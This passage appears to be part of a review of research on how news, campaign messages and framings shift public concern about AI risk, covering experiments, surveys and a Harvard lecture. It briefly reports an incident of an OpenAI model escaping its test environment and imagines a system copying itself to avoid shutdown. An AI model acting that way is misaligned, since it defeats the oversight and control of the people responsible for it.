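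Concern rose after every kind of story. It rose more after the stories about individuals, but only by 0.06 points on the concern measure (p = 0.016). Reading any story therefore probably affects concern more than whom the story is about. It is hard to say how much more, because there was no comparison group that read no story.

The researchers attributed the difference to vividness. Participants rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, and once the analysis accounted for those ratings, the type of victim made no further detectable difference. (A caption in the published summary reverses the vividness result, apparently by mistake.) The explanation fits the availability heuristic, since a vivid case is easier to recall. But people might also have rated a story as vivid because it had already upset them, and the ratings can't rule this out.

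Extinction is hard to cover in this kind of writing because it has no victims yet, so the researchers invented one. Their most compelling story was about a person harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was the only story set in the future, while the others came from news reports.

### Which risks to stress

The critics behind the distraction hypothesis want less talk of extinction because they think other harms are more urgent. Some people who fear extinction have reached a similar conclusion because they think talking about it doesn't get the public to act.

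Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They aren't neutral, since two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk, another works for the campaign agency Blue State, and the paper is advice to campaigners. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

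Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health scored lower, and existential risk scored lowest. It ranked last or second to last for most groups in the sample, and as high as fourth only among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages well because people can't favor all of them. Some message has to come last, though, so the method can't show that the lowest-ranked one has no effect. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can also lower the theme's average. This happened to mental health, where a message about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt reality scored very badly. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, the neutral point.

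Willingness to act is also a different outcome from concern. A person can believe that AI might kill everyone and see no point in writing to a congresswoman, while a parent who is only mildly worried about chatbots may sign a petition to keep them out of a primary school. So this ranking doesn't conflict with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that existential headlines raise perceived risk. Trippenbach and colleagues also asked people to predict their own behaviour and did not observe it. In the team's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

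Other campaigners have reported similar rankings. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay from 2026, cites a randomised British study in which 3,467 adults read about different AI harms. Extinction was the least mobilising, scoring 14 out of 100. The essay also compares the campaign group PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London, with a petition that got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. This comparison is less persuasive than the study, because signing a petition takes less effort than attending a protest and the town's residents were opposing a specific local building.

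Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction does so badly because people shut out reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers that have no link to their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI. The first looks doubtful because readers of the frightening article in Johanna's experiment rated the danger higher and gave more support to a pause. The lack of a personal link seems more plausible, and it fits the strong results for jobs and children.

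Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which the consultancy tested messages on AI risk in July and August 2026. One script combined the themes by moving from present problems to catastrophe. The last step was received poorly when it relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, especially by conservatives. People found catastrophe much more plausible after a revised script described a real incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment. This approach is promising, but its effect hasn't been measured, because the consultancy also changed other parts of the script and the groups were small and not randomly assigned.

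In the July groups, people supported the six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. If the same is true of the wider public, campaigners may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction to win support for rules that would make it less likely.

It is hard to turn concern about present harms into protection against catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over jobs or children's safety will produce general measures that do both, such as testing before release and independent audits, but they concede that it might produce only age limits on chatbots. A campaigner who mainly fears extinction could win a child-safety law that does nothing to reduce that risk. But if Hoes and Gilardi are right that worry about one kind of harm doesn't reduce worry about the other, campaigners can talk about both.

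### Why some texts had more effect

Part of the variation comes from how the researchers measured change. The Existential Risk Observatory found an average rise of 6.8 percentage points in the estimated chance of extinction, while AI Impacts found a rise of 1.3 points on a similar question. Neither study had a comparison group that read nothing, but their materials differed. The Observatory used whole articles and videos from well-known outlets, while AI Impacts used short arguments with no famous name attached.

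The size of the effect also depends on which opinion is measured. Expectations about AI in general changed most, by up to 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Views about policy changed less or not at all, though the Oxford experiment was a partial exception. A reader can become more pessimistic about AI in a few seconds, but support for a universal basic income also depends on views on taxes and welfare.

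The results only partly support the prediction, from research on hazards, that texts about unfamiliar risks have more effect than texts about familiar ones. Headlines about existential risk raised perceived risk, while forecasts about jobs, a subject on which most people already had a view, changed little. But the largest effects came from the articles about jobs, schools and health care, which are also familiar subjects. Those articles were longer and entirely one-sided, and their readers answered questions about the same subjects they had just read about. No experiment here varied only familiarity.

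### Paid readers, one-sided texts and short delays

Nearly all these participants had signed up to take paid surveys, so the average effect on them may differ from the effect on the whole country if some kinds of people react more strongly than others. The Existential Risk Observatory found signs of such differences, with larger changes among women and people with a bachelor's degree. Participants also read more carefully than most of the public would. Hou and colleagues, for example, paid each participant $16.50 and excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong.

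Participants may also guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want. This is a serious problem for the studies that asked the same question before and after the reading. It can't explain all the results, because Menon and Zhang's participants could surely tell that a forecast of mass unemployment was supposed to alarm them, and they still didn't ask for new policies. Researchers could reduce the problem by presenting the text in one survey and asking the questions a week later in another that seems unrelated.

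A bigger weakness of these experiments is that their texts are one-sided. In everyday life, people who hear that AI could kill everyone also hear that this is nonsense. AI Impacts tested the effect of counterarguments by accident. In its first round, 40 participants read arguments that each had counterarguments listed underneath, and 21 lowered their estimate of the risk while only 7 raised it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, participants raised their estimates on average. The first round was very small and the counterarguments always came last, so this doesn't show that the case against AI risk is stronger. It does suggest that one-sided experiments overstate the effect of a warning in a real debate.

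None of these experiments tested whether the effects last, and neither did *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed the audience at a Harvard lecture in March that year. The Existential Risk Observatory didn't test this either, but it cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect tends to persist.

Newer evidence from other topics suggests that such effects may not last. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments where people discussed an issue with an AI system or a human persuader. Researchers contacted 2,782 of them again, typically ten months later. The AI's effect had shrunk to 14% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines faded as much as the AI's did, a rise of 0.28 points would shrink to about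 0.04 points after ten months, far too little for most polls to detect.

People see many headlines in a year, which could keep renewing the effect, but repeated exposure may do less than a single experiment suggests. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compares one conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot to eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use with hidden persuasion. The conversation shifted political attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of use shifted them by 0.034. Reading the news is different from using a chatbot, but people skim the news too, and unlike paid study participants, they have no financial incentive to finish an article.

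## How understanding and familiarity change the response

In AI Impacts' poll, most people kept the same estimate after reading an argument about AI risk, and the rest either raised it or lowered it. How much they already knew may explain part of that difference. People who say that ignorance makes the public nervous about AI often fail to separate the claim that people who know less about AI are more worried about it from the claim that their worry is easier to change.

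How worried people are about AI doesn't determine how easily they become more worried. A retired plumber who has never thought about extinction from AI might put the chance at 2%, then raise it to 20% after watching one documentary. A programmer might have said 30% for years and no longer react to documentaries.

### A simple model of changing one's mind

One way to picture the second claim is to treat a person's new estimate as a weighted average of what they believed before and what they have just heard:

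new estimate = (k0 × old estimate + k1 × message) / (k0 + k1)

Here k0 is the weight a person gives to their old estimate, and k1 is the weight they give to the message. The formula is only an illustration, and the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose two people both think there is a 30% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and both hear a speaker put it at 70%. They trust the speaker equally, with k1 at 3 for both. One is a newcomer whose 30% was little more than a guess, so k0 is 1. The other is informed and reached 30% after a lot of reading, so k0 is 9.

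- Newcomer: (1 × 30 + 3 × 70) / 4 = 60%
- Informed person: (9 × 30 + 3 × 70) / 12 = 40%

They started out equally worried, but the newcomer moved three times as far. If the speaker had put the chance at 10%, the newcomer would again have moved three times as far, dropping to 15% while the informed person dropped to 25%. The model therefore suggests that newcomers' worry depends more than informed people's on what they heard last, but it gives no reason to expect newcomers to be more worried in general.

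If the weights stand for amounts of evidence, they also add up. After the talk, the newcomer's estimate has a weight of 4, so an identical second talk would raise it only from 60% to 64%. The newcomer should also feel much surer than before, because the weight has quadrupled, while the informed person's has grown by only a third.

People may give the message different weights. A newcomer who can't follow the argument might give it a weight of only 0.5 and end up at 43%, hardly further than the informed person. Someone who has heard the whole argument before might give it almost no weight because it contains nothing new, so a small change among informed people doesn't show that they are stubborn.

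### The Harvard lecture

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then led a conversation of about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be better able to understand human goals because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

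For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that nobody did much to hold back the companies developing it. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages. Among the 89 people whose before and after answers they could match, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. After the event, 29 people chose a higher range, 6 a lower one, and 54 the same one.

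| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about the arguments before.)

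Before the talk, there was no significant link in this audience between familiarity with the subject and people's estimates. People who had heard less about the subject changed their estimates more after the talk, as the model predicts.

The shifts were much smaller than in the invented example. If everyone started at about 50% and the event amounted to a message of 95% (a guess based on the book's title), people with a little familiarity moved about a quarter of the way toward the message, and people with a great deal moved about 7% of the way. In the model, that means they gave their old estimates roughly 3 and 14 times as much weight as the message, respectively. If Kestin's counterarguments brought the overall message below 95%, people gave it somewhat more weight than this.

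The decline in the table is also uneven. The groups are so small that +12 and +10 are practically the same result, and the real drop comes between people with moderate familiarity and those with a great deal. The changes in confidence fit better. On a five-point scale, confidence rose by 0.8 among people with a little familiarity, compared with 0.3 in the whole sample.

It is harder to say whether individuals behaved as the model suggests. In the model, everyone changes their view at least slightly, but three-quarters of the people with a great deal of familiarity gave the same answer both times. The answer ranges may be too wide to show small changes, since someone who went from 42% to 58% would have ticked the same box twice. Alternatively, a few people may have changed their minds substantially and the rest not at all.

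The model can't explain why the experts' estimates fell, because a weighted average always lies between its two inputs. A message higher than someone's old estimate can therefore never lower that estimate. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments, which would mean they took a different message from the event than everyone else. But only two of the ten experts changed their estimates, each by about one range, which could easily be chance (p = 0.25).

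The audience was also unusual. People had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with that title, and their median estimate before the talk was 50%. The median was 5% when other researchers asked AI researchers a similar question in 2023. Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys, so the results may leave out people who left unconvinced.

The survey had no comparison group that attended a different lecture, so the rise could partly reflect politeness towards the speaker or the pressure of sitting in a room full of worried people. The survey was anonymous, which should have reduced these effects. Soares was the speaker and a co-author, so he had an interest in the talk being persuasive.

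Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Someone shaken by the talk might well decide that they had known very little beforehand, which could produce some of the pattern in the table even if prior familiarity made no difference. People also rated their own familiarity, so the survey measured how much they thought they had heard, not how well they understood it.

In the German part of the phone radiation experiment, safety tips raised worry more among people who already thought about the subject often. Thinking about a risk isn't the same as knowing about it, but if having a settled view were all that mattered, the tips should have affected these people less.

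### The same text, opposite reactions

The formula treats a message as a single number that means the same to everyone. That works when a speaker says "70%", but most texts about a new technology mention both benefits and dangers, and readers have to decide for themselves what the overall message is.

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, was a good subject for studying the effect of familiarity in 2006. Few Americans knew anything about it, but those who did mostly approved. Some researchers inferred that everyone else would also approve once they learned more, which *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008) calls the familiarity hypothesis.

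*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) describes the experiment behind that article. In December 2006, the researchers surveyed about 1,850 Americans from a panel weighted to match the population. About 1,500 read only a short, neutral definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as better computers and medical treatments, and one on possible risks, such as harmful breathable particles and tiny spying devices. Everyone then said whether the benefits or the risks were greater.

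The researchers also measured people's values. In their terms, individualists want government to leave markets and individuals alone, while communitarians put more weight on the interests of the group. Hierarchs are comfortable with established authority and differences in rank, and egalitarians aren't. In the table, 4 means the benefits greatly outweigh the risks and 1 means the reverse.

| Group | Definition only | Definition plus benefits and risks |
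|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Already familiar with nanotechnology | 3.23 | 3.11 |
| Not familiar | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |

Among people who had known little about nanotechnology, the extra information made individualists more favourable and communitarians less so, although both groups had read the same two paragraphs. These shifts cancelled out, so the information made no difference on average. Taken alone, that average would seem to contradict the model, under which newcomers should have been the easiest to move.

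Kahan and colleagues attribute this to "cultural cognition", the tendency to believe that things one admires are also safe. Even without knowing any chemistry, someone who admires business notices the stain-resistant clothing and faster computers, while someone who distrusts business notices the untested particles.

The evidence is weaker than the researchers' claim that it "strongly confirmed" their theory. No group defined by its values moved by more than 0.16 points on a four-point scale, and only 350 people read the longer text. The researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance, yet the split between hierarchs and egalitarians was significant only at the loose 0.10 level. The split between individualists and communitarians is more convincing because it was significant at the usual 0.05 level. The averages by values include people already familiar with the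 subject, but more than four in five participants were new to it.

If the result is right, a low k0 makes people easy to move but doesn't determine the direction. A warning that AI needs strict government control could alarm one newcomer about AI and another about the government. In the Harvard survey, nobody with only a little familiarity moved down, but the audience had chosen to come, so it probably included few people hostile to the message.

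In the formula, the weight people give to a message also depends partly on whether the speaker seems to share their values. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes a second experiment, in which the researchers attributed arguments about nanotechnology to fictional experts. People tended to side with the experts whose values seemed closest to their own, whatever position those experts took. When experts with values like theirs appeared on both sides of the debate, people with different outlooks disagreed less.

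### Why the familiar can be more favourable

Learning about nanotechnology didn't make people in the experiment like it, so the experiment doesn't explain why those who already knew about it liked it so much. Among people who had heard "some" or "a lot" about it, 81% thought the benefits were greater than the risks and 17% thought the risks were greater. Among everyone else, the split was 47% to 40%.

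Kahan and colleagues found that people who knew about nanotechnology were also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership, nuclear power, genetically modified food and pornography. Learning about nanotechnology can't plausibly have made them less worried about mad cow disease. Some people probably worry less about many kinds of risk and are also more likely to read about new technology.

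Men, people with more education and individualists were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology. The researchers estimated that a strongly individualist white man with a doctorate had a 63% chance of knowing at least something about it, compared with 10% for a Black American who was average in every other way. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan explains that people enthusiastic about technology tend to hear about new inventions before others.

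This is a good reason not to read too much into polls in which frequent users of AI like it more. Still, the experiment only showed that two balanced paragraphs didn't produce approval, and years of reading about or working with a technology might. When Kahan and colleagues compared possible influences on people's views of nanotechnology, how good or bad it made them feel had the strongest link, and prior knowledge came second, with a link about half as strong.

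Feelings may explain how people had a view of nanotechnology at all. Although 81% had heard little or nothing about it, 89% were willing to say whether its benefits or its risks were greater. Their views correlated with how they felt about older dangers, such as nuclear power and global warming. The same may be true of AI, since a person who has never read about it may still have strong feelings about technology companies. A newcomer's k0 is therefore unlikely to be zero.

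### Whether people who know less are more afraid

Most people expect those who know more about AI to want to use it more. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked four groups whether this was so, and about two-thirds or more of each said yes. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who know more about AI.

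Tully and colleagues found the opposite, that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. They measured this knowledge, which they call AI literacy, with multiple-choice tests of 17 or 25 questions instead of asking people to rate their own knowledge. In a sample of 1,006 people chosen to resemble the American population, lower scorers were more willing to let AI do tasks such as inventing a recipe or planning a date. A person with ten fewer correct answers out of 25 was, on average, about one point closer to preferring AI on a seven-point scale. Among 234 American students, lower scorers were more willing to use a chatbot for their essays. In another sample, lower scorers had used AI tools more often in the previous six months.

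People who know less about AI are not necessarily less afraid of it. One of the studies, with 1,000 people, measured fear separately. Participants rated, on seven-point scales, how much they feared that AI would turn against humans, make them obsolete, make them lose their humanity, or leave them unable to connect with each other. The table shows how much these ratings differed for each extra correct answer on the 17-question test.

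| Answer on a seven-point scale | Difference per extra correct answer |
|---|---|
| Readiness to adopt AI products | −0.04 |
| AI seems magical | −0.13 |
| AI inspires awe | −0.14 |
| AI is capable | +0.07 |
| Fear of what AI will do to humanity | −0.09 |

People who knew less about AI were more afraid of it and thought it was less capable, but they were also more willing to use it. Tully and colleagues attribute this willingness to awe. Someone who doesn't know how a chatbot produces a joke may think it has a sense of humour, which seems magical, while someone who knows that it works by matching patterns in text is less impressed. A person can feel this awe and still be afraid of AI.

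Despite its title, this study gives modest support to the idea that ignorance and fear go together. Most people's knowledge scores were close together, and someone with a fairly low score (one standard deviation below average) would be only about 0.2 points more afraid than the average person. The researchers also didn't test whether teaching people about AI changed their fear, so knowledge may reduce fear, or frightened people may avoid learning about AI.

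The link between knowledge and willingness to use AI also depends on the task. In the last of the studies, people who knew more were less keen on AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as emotion or humour, but keener on it for other tasks. This may help explain why other researchers have reached different results. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, describe work by Horowitz and colleagues, who found that people with more knowledge and experience of AI were more supportive of self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. Driving, at least, doesn't seem to need those human qualities. But this explanation is a guess, and the studies also measured knowledge differently.

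Tully and colleagues found the same pattern across 27 countries, where those with higher AI literacy tended to show less readiness for AI products. This comparison is weaker because the national literacy measure counts things like AI-related jobs, programming activity and online courses, so it can be high even where most citizens know little about AI. When the researchers accounted for national differences in health, schooling and income, the link shrank by about two-fifths but remained statistically significant.

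Other studies mostly link knowledge to a more positive view of AI. Palm and colleagues cite German research by Said and colleagues in which people who knew more saw lower risks and greater benefits. They also cite O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, who found that graduate students in computing were more positive than the general public. People who study computing probably liked computers to begin with, so the second comparison has the same weakness as the early nanotechnology polls.

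Horowitz and colleagues found an exception for autonomous weapons, where knowing more didn't go with more support. This fits Dreksler and colleagues' conclusion that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic, but can also be more worried about certain risks or uses. AI researchers, for example, see far more benefit in AI than the public does but worry about many of the same harms. A person who learns how a language model works may stop fearing that it hates them and start worrying about how easily it could write convincing fraudulent emails.

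*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 publications on public attitudes to AI and argues that support and resistance depend on ethical views and relationships with institutions as well as knowledge. For example, trust in AI for medical diagnosis may come partly from trust in the health system that uses it. A patient can therefore trust the AI without knowing anything about the software.

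Biały and colleagues also found almost no empirical research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most things a person can. Most of what researchers know about the link between knowledge and worry concerns AI in general or uses such as surgery and driving. It is still largely unknown whether people who understand AI better are more or less afraid of extinction. The fear questions that Tully and colleagues used come close to measuring this, but they combined AI turning on humanity with people losing touch with each other, and someone could easily fear one and not the other.

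### Knowing little and feeling sure

People often cite opposition to genetically modified food as an example of fear that comes from ignorance. Most scientists think such food is as safe as any other, but many people don't want to eat it. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019) measured both what people knew and what they thought they knew.

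The researchers first asked 501 American adults how opposed to and concerned about gene-modified food they were, then how well they understood it. Participants then judged whether 15 statements about science were true or false. One was about whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and five were about genetics. Participants gained more points for a correct answer, and lost more for a wrong one, if they said they were certain.

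Stronger opponents scored lower on the test and rated their own understanding higher. Between people with no opposition and those with the most extreme opposition, the average score fell by about 8 points on a scale from −45 to 45, and self-rated understanding rose by about 1.6 points on a seven-point scale. People with almost no opposition also rated their understanding a little higher than people with slightly more opposition did. Feeling well informed is probably common among people with a strong view on either side.

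The order of the questions could have caused this, if people who had just said they were strongly opposed felt they had to claim some expertise. Fernbach and colleagues therefore reversed the order in another study and got nearly the same result. They also checked whether opponents had objections that science can't answer, such as religious ones. But 73% of the people with any concern or opposition gave food safety or health as their main reason, and extreme opponents were more likely than moderate ones to give these reasons.

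Results from Europe were less clear. In new surveys in France and Germany, stronger opponents of gene-modified food again thought they knew more, but they didn't score significantly lower on knowledge. In a much larger European survey from 2005, stronger opponents knew less in 20 of 25 countries. Even so, the link was weak, and in France and Germany differences in knowledge could account for only about 3% of the differences in opposition.

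The pattern didn't hold for climate change, where people who rejected the scientific consensus knew about as much as those who accepted it. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that once a subject becomes political, people take their views from their own side and what they know matters less. Opposition to genetically modified food had no such political divide. American views of AI are somewhere in between. Majorities of both parties want more regulation, but the parties disagree more than they used to about how serious the risks are. If that disagreement keeps growing, any link between knowledge and worry may weaken.

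All these results are correlations, and a test about electrons doesn't measure how well someone understands genetically modified crops. The results still matter for the updating model, because the weight people give to their old estimate probably depends on how much they think they know. A strong opponent of the crops with a low test score but high confidence would update like the informed person in the example, moving from 30% to 40% instead of 60%.

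The newcomers at Harvard were people who said they had heard little about the subject. They knew their knowledge was limited, which may be why they were willing to change their views. People who know just as little about AI but feel sure of their views might not have changed them at all. The existing studies can't settle this, because Tully and colleagues tested people's knowledge but didn't give them a warning, and Kestin and Soares didn't test the knowledge of the people they warned.

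A better experiment would first measure participants' tested and self-rated knowledge of AI, then give a random half of them a warning. If self-rated knowledge predicted whose views changed and test scores didn't, campaigners and companies would have more reason to worry about people who are confident in their knowledge than about uninformed people.

Fernbach and colleagues suggest that people may need to notice the gaps in their knowledge before they will learn anything. Trying to explain something can reveal these gaps, since earlier researchers found that people rate their understanding lower afterwards. The Irish participants who had to write down what they understood by electromagnetic fields may have noticed such gaps just before they rated the risk. A similar exercise might make people more open to a warning about AI, but by the same reasoning also to reassurance.

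## Describing AI as alien, autonomous or threatening

People who warn the public about AI can describe the same system as a computer program that makes mistakes, a tool that criminals can misuse, or an alien mind that nobody controls. The headlines and articles in earlier experiments gave people new facts and arguments along with a new description, so they can't show how much the description itself matters. To find that out, researchers have to change only the description and keep everything else the same.

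### How a description can raise perceived risk

Calling AI an agent implies that it has aims of its own. Replacing a weak bolt in a bridge removes the danger the bolt posed, but something with aims might look for another way to achieve them after people block the first. People who picture AI this way have reason to expect harm that spreads or keeps coming back, which should raise AI's score on the dread factor.

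An agent is also harder to control. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool can imagine switching it off, whereas an "autonomous" AI acts without waiting for permission. Dread also includes the feeling that a hazard is uncontrollable. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that Americans' strongest concern about AI science was unintended consequences. That fits a fear of losing control, although it could also cover unplanned job losses.

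Calling AI "alien" also suggests that it is new and unlike us, which should raise its score on the unknown factor. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people resisted AI because they saw it as opaque, emotionless, rigid, autonomous and nonhuman. But in the 2013 hazard ratings, people judged hazards that scored higher on the unknown factor to be less risky. If "alien" frightens people, it may be because of what the word implies about control.

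AI's similarity to humans can also frighten people. Pauketat and colleagues describe research suggesting that people feel more threatened when nonhumans have abilities that seem uniquely human, such as governing themselves, than when they have abilities that other animals share, such as feeling pain. By this account, an AI with its own aims is threatening partly because it resembles us. The phrase "alien mind" suggests both difference from humans and similarity to them, so even if it alarmed people, it would be hard to tell which was the cause.

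### Where AI falls on the two factors

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, measured generative AI on both factors. In April 2025, 300 Italian workers, just over half of them in IT, rated seven digital hazards on seven-point scales. The dread score averages five ratings, including how uncontrollable, terrifying and deadly the hazard seemed. The unknown score averages four, including how new it seemed and how well experts understood it.

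| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of online passwords | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Browsing the internet | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI had by far the highest unknown score, but people rated it less risky than everything else on the list except web browsing. Its dread score ranked in the middle. Carbone and colleagues place AI in the "high-dread" part of their map, but its dread score was only 0.39 points above the midpoint of the scale and lower than malware's.

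People who dreaded generative AI more also thought it was riskier (correlation 0.47, the highest for any of the seven hazards). How unknown it seemed had no detectable link with perceived risk (−0.05). This agrees with the 2013 ratings and suggests that a description will raise perceived risk mainly if it makes people dread AI more.

These workers were rating fairly tame technology. The questionnaire defined generative AI as software that produces images, text or video, and gave ChatGPT as an example. A system that copies itself to avoid being shut down would probably have scored higher on dread. The dread score also includes how many people are exposed to a hazard and whether they chose to be, so an average of 4.39 could mean that the workers found AI terrifying or just that they thought it was widespread.

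The scores also cannot show whether people dread AI more than nuclear power. Carbone and colleagues included only digital hazards, and nuclear power's score of 5.28 in the 2013 study came from a single question about dread.

AI's risk rating may be low partly because people find AI useful. According to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), studies of many technologies have found that people tend to see the more useful ones as safer. For example, an office worker who uses ChatGPT every day but sees no benefit in malware might rate AI as the less risky of the two.

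The two factors may also be less separate than they seemed in the original research on 30 hazards. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 possible sources of risk, including AI. Two dimensions again accounted for most of the variation (almost 80%), but nearly all of that came from the one resembling dread. How new a risk was, and whether the people exposed knew about it, were linked to this dimension at least as closely as to the other. It may therefore be too simple to say that "uncontrollable" affects dread and "alien" affects the unknown factor.

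*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found no improvement in views of AI between 2024 and 2025, even though more Americans had started using it. If people disliked AI mainly because it was new, their views should have improved as they got used to it. But one year is a short time, and AI changes so quickly that it may still seem new to people who use it every day.

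### Changing only the description

Pauketat and colleagues ran four experiments on descriptions of AI, with 2,702 American adults from Prolific. Participants read about Corion, a made-up "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks up information. In the autonomous version, Corion could switch itself on whenever it liked. One day, when a cool breeze came in, it switched itself on and abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat. In the other version, Corion couldn't switch itself on and stayed off until somebody needed a calculation.

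The researchers also varied whether Corion was sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. The sentient Corion took intense pleasure in the breeze and stayed in a good mood for the rest of the day, while the other Corion felt nothing. The last two experiments combined the descriptions, so Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

Participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be to people and said whether they supported bans on some advanced kinds of AI. The table shows how each description changed their answers.

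| Experiment | People | Autonomous: perceived harm | Autonomous: support for bans | Sentient: perceived harm | Sentient: support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Higher (p = 0.025) | No clear change | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | Not tested | Higher (p = 0.011) | Higher (p = 0.016) |
| 3 | 741 | Higher (p = 0.001) | No clear change | No clear change | Lower (p = 0.037) |
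| 4 | 1,451 | Higher (p = 0.043) | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Describing Corion as autonomous raised perceived harm in all three experiments that tested it, but not by much. Perceived harm rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale (0.28 standard deviations) in Experiment 1, and by only about 0.1 standard deviations in Experiment 4, by far the largest experiment. The effect was small even though participants in Experiment 1 saw the two versions of Corion as very different in autonomy, rating the autonomous one 75 out of 100 on average and the other one 12.

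The effect may have been small partly because the harm questions were about robots and AI in general. A reader could find Corion creepy without thinking any worse of ChatGPT. Corion also did nothing hostile, so the experiments tested autonomy without any threat. A story in which Corion resisted its owners might have had a much larger effect.

The results for sentience are harder to interpret. In Experiment 2, reading about a sentient Corion raised both perceived harm and support for bans. Neither result held up in the larger experiments, and in Experiment 3 support for bans fell. Pauketat and colleagues offer two explanations. Experiment 3 took place after the release of ChatGPT, when people were hearing different things about AI. Participants in Experiment 2 may also have assumed that an AI with feelings would act independently. They had read nothing about Corion's independence, but they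 rated the sentient Corion about 37 points higher for autonomy than the one without feelings. Participants in the later experiments were told whether Corion was autonomous, so they had less need to guess.

The second explanation fits the other results well. If it is right, people fear what an AI might do on its own more than the possibility that it has feelings.

Earlier researchers had found that an AI that could both think and feel was scarier than one that could do only one. Pauketat and colleagues only partly reproduced a similar result. In Experiment 3, people who read about a Corion that was both autonomous and sentient saw more harm in AI than those who read about one that was neither. In Experiment 4, perceived harm did not differ clearly between any two versions.

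The added worry was too small to test whether people can become more worried without wanting stricter rules, though the results on bans might suggest that they can. In Experiment 4, people who saw more harm in AI were more likely to support bans, with a correlation of 0.58. Even if that link were entirely causal, a rise of 0.1 standard deviations in perceived harm would have raised support for bans by only about 0.06 standard deviations, too little for an experiment with 1,451 people to detect reliably. One of the ban questions was also about "AI-enhanced humans", which has little to do with an assistant that switches itself on. Pauketat and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who read about autonomous robots felt more threatened and gave more support to halting robotics research.

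Describing AI as autonomous also made people more sympathetic to it. In Experiment 1, agreement that AIs deserve decent treatment rose by about 0.6 points, slightly more than perceived harm did. The experiment may have encouraged this sympathy, because all participants also read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped for the day. Still, a campaigner who presents AI as a being with its own goals may persuade some people that it is dangerous and others that it has rights.

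What AI is called may matter, as well as how it is described. Pauketat and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted automated decisions more when they thought about a specific field, such as public health, than when they thought about "AI" in general. In another, people's opinions of an online recruiter depended partly on whether it was an AI, a computer system or a human.

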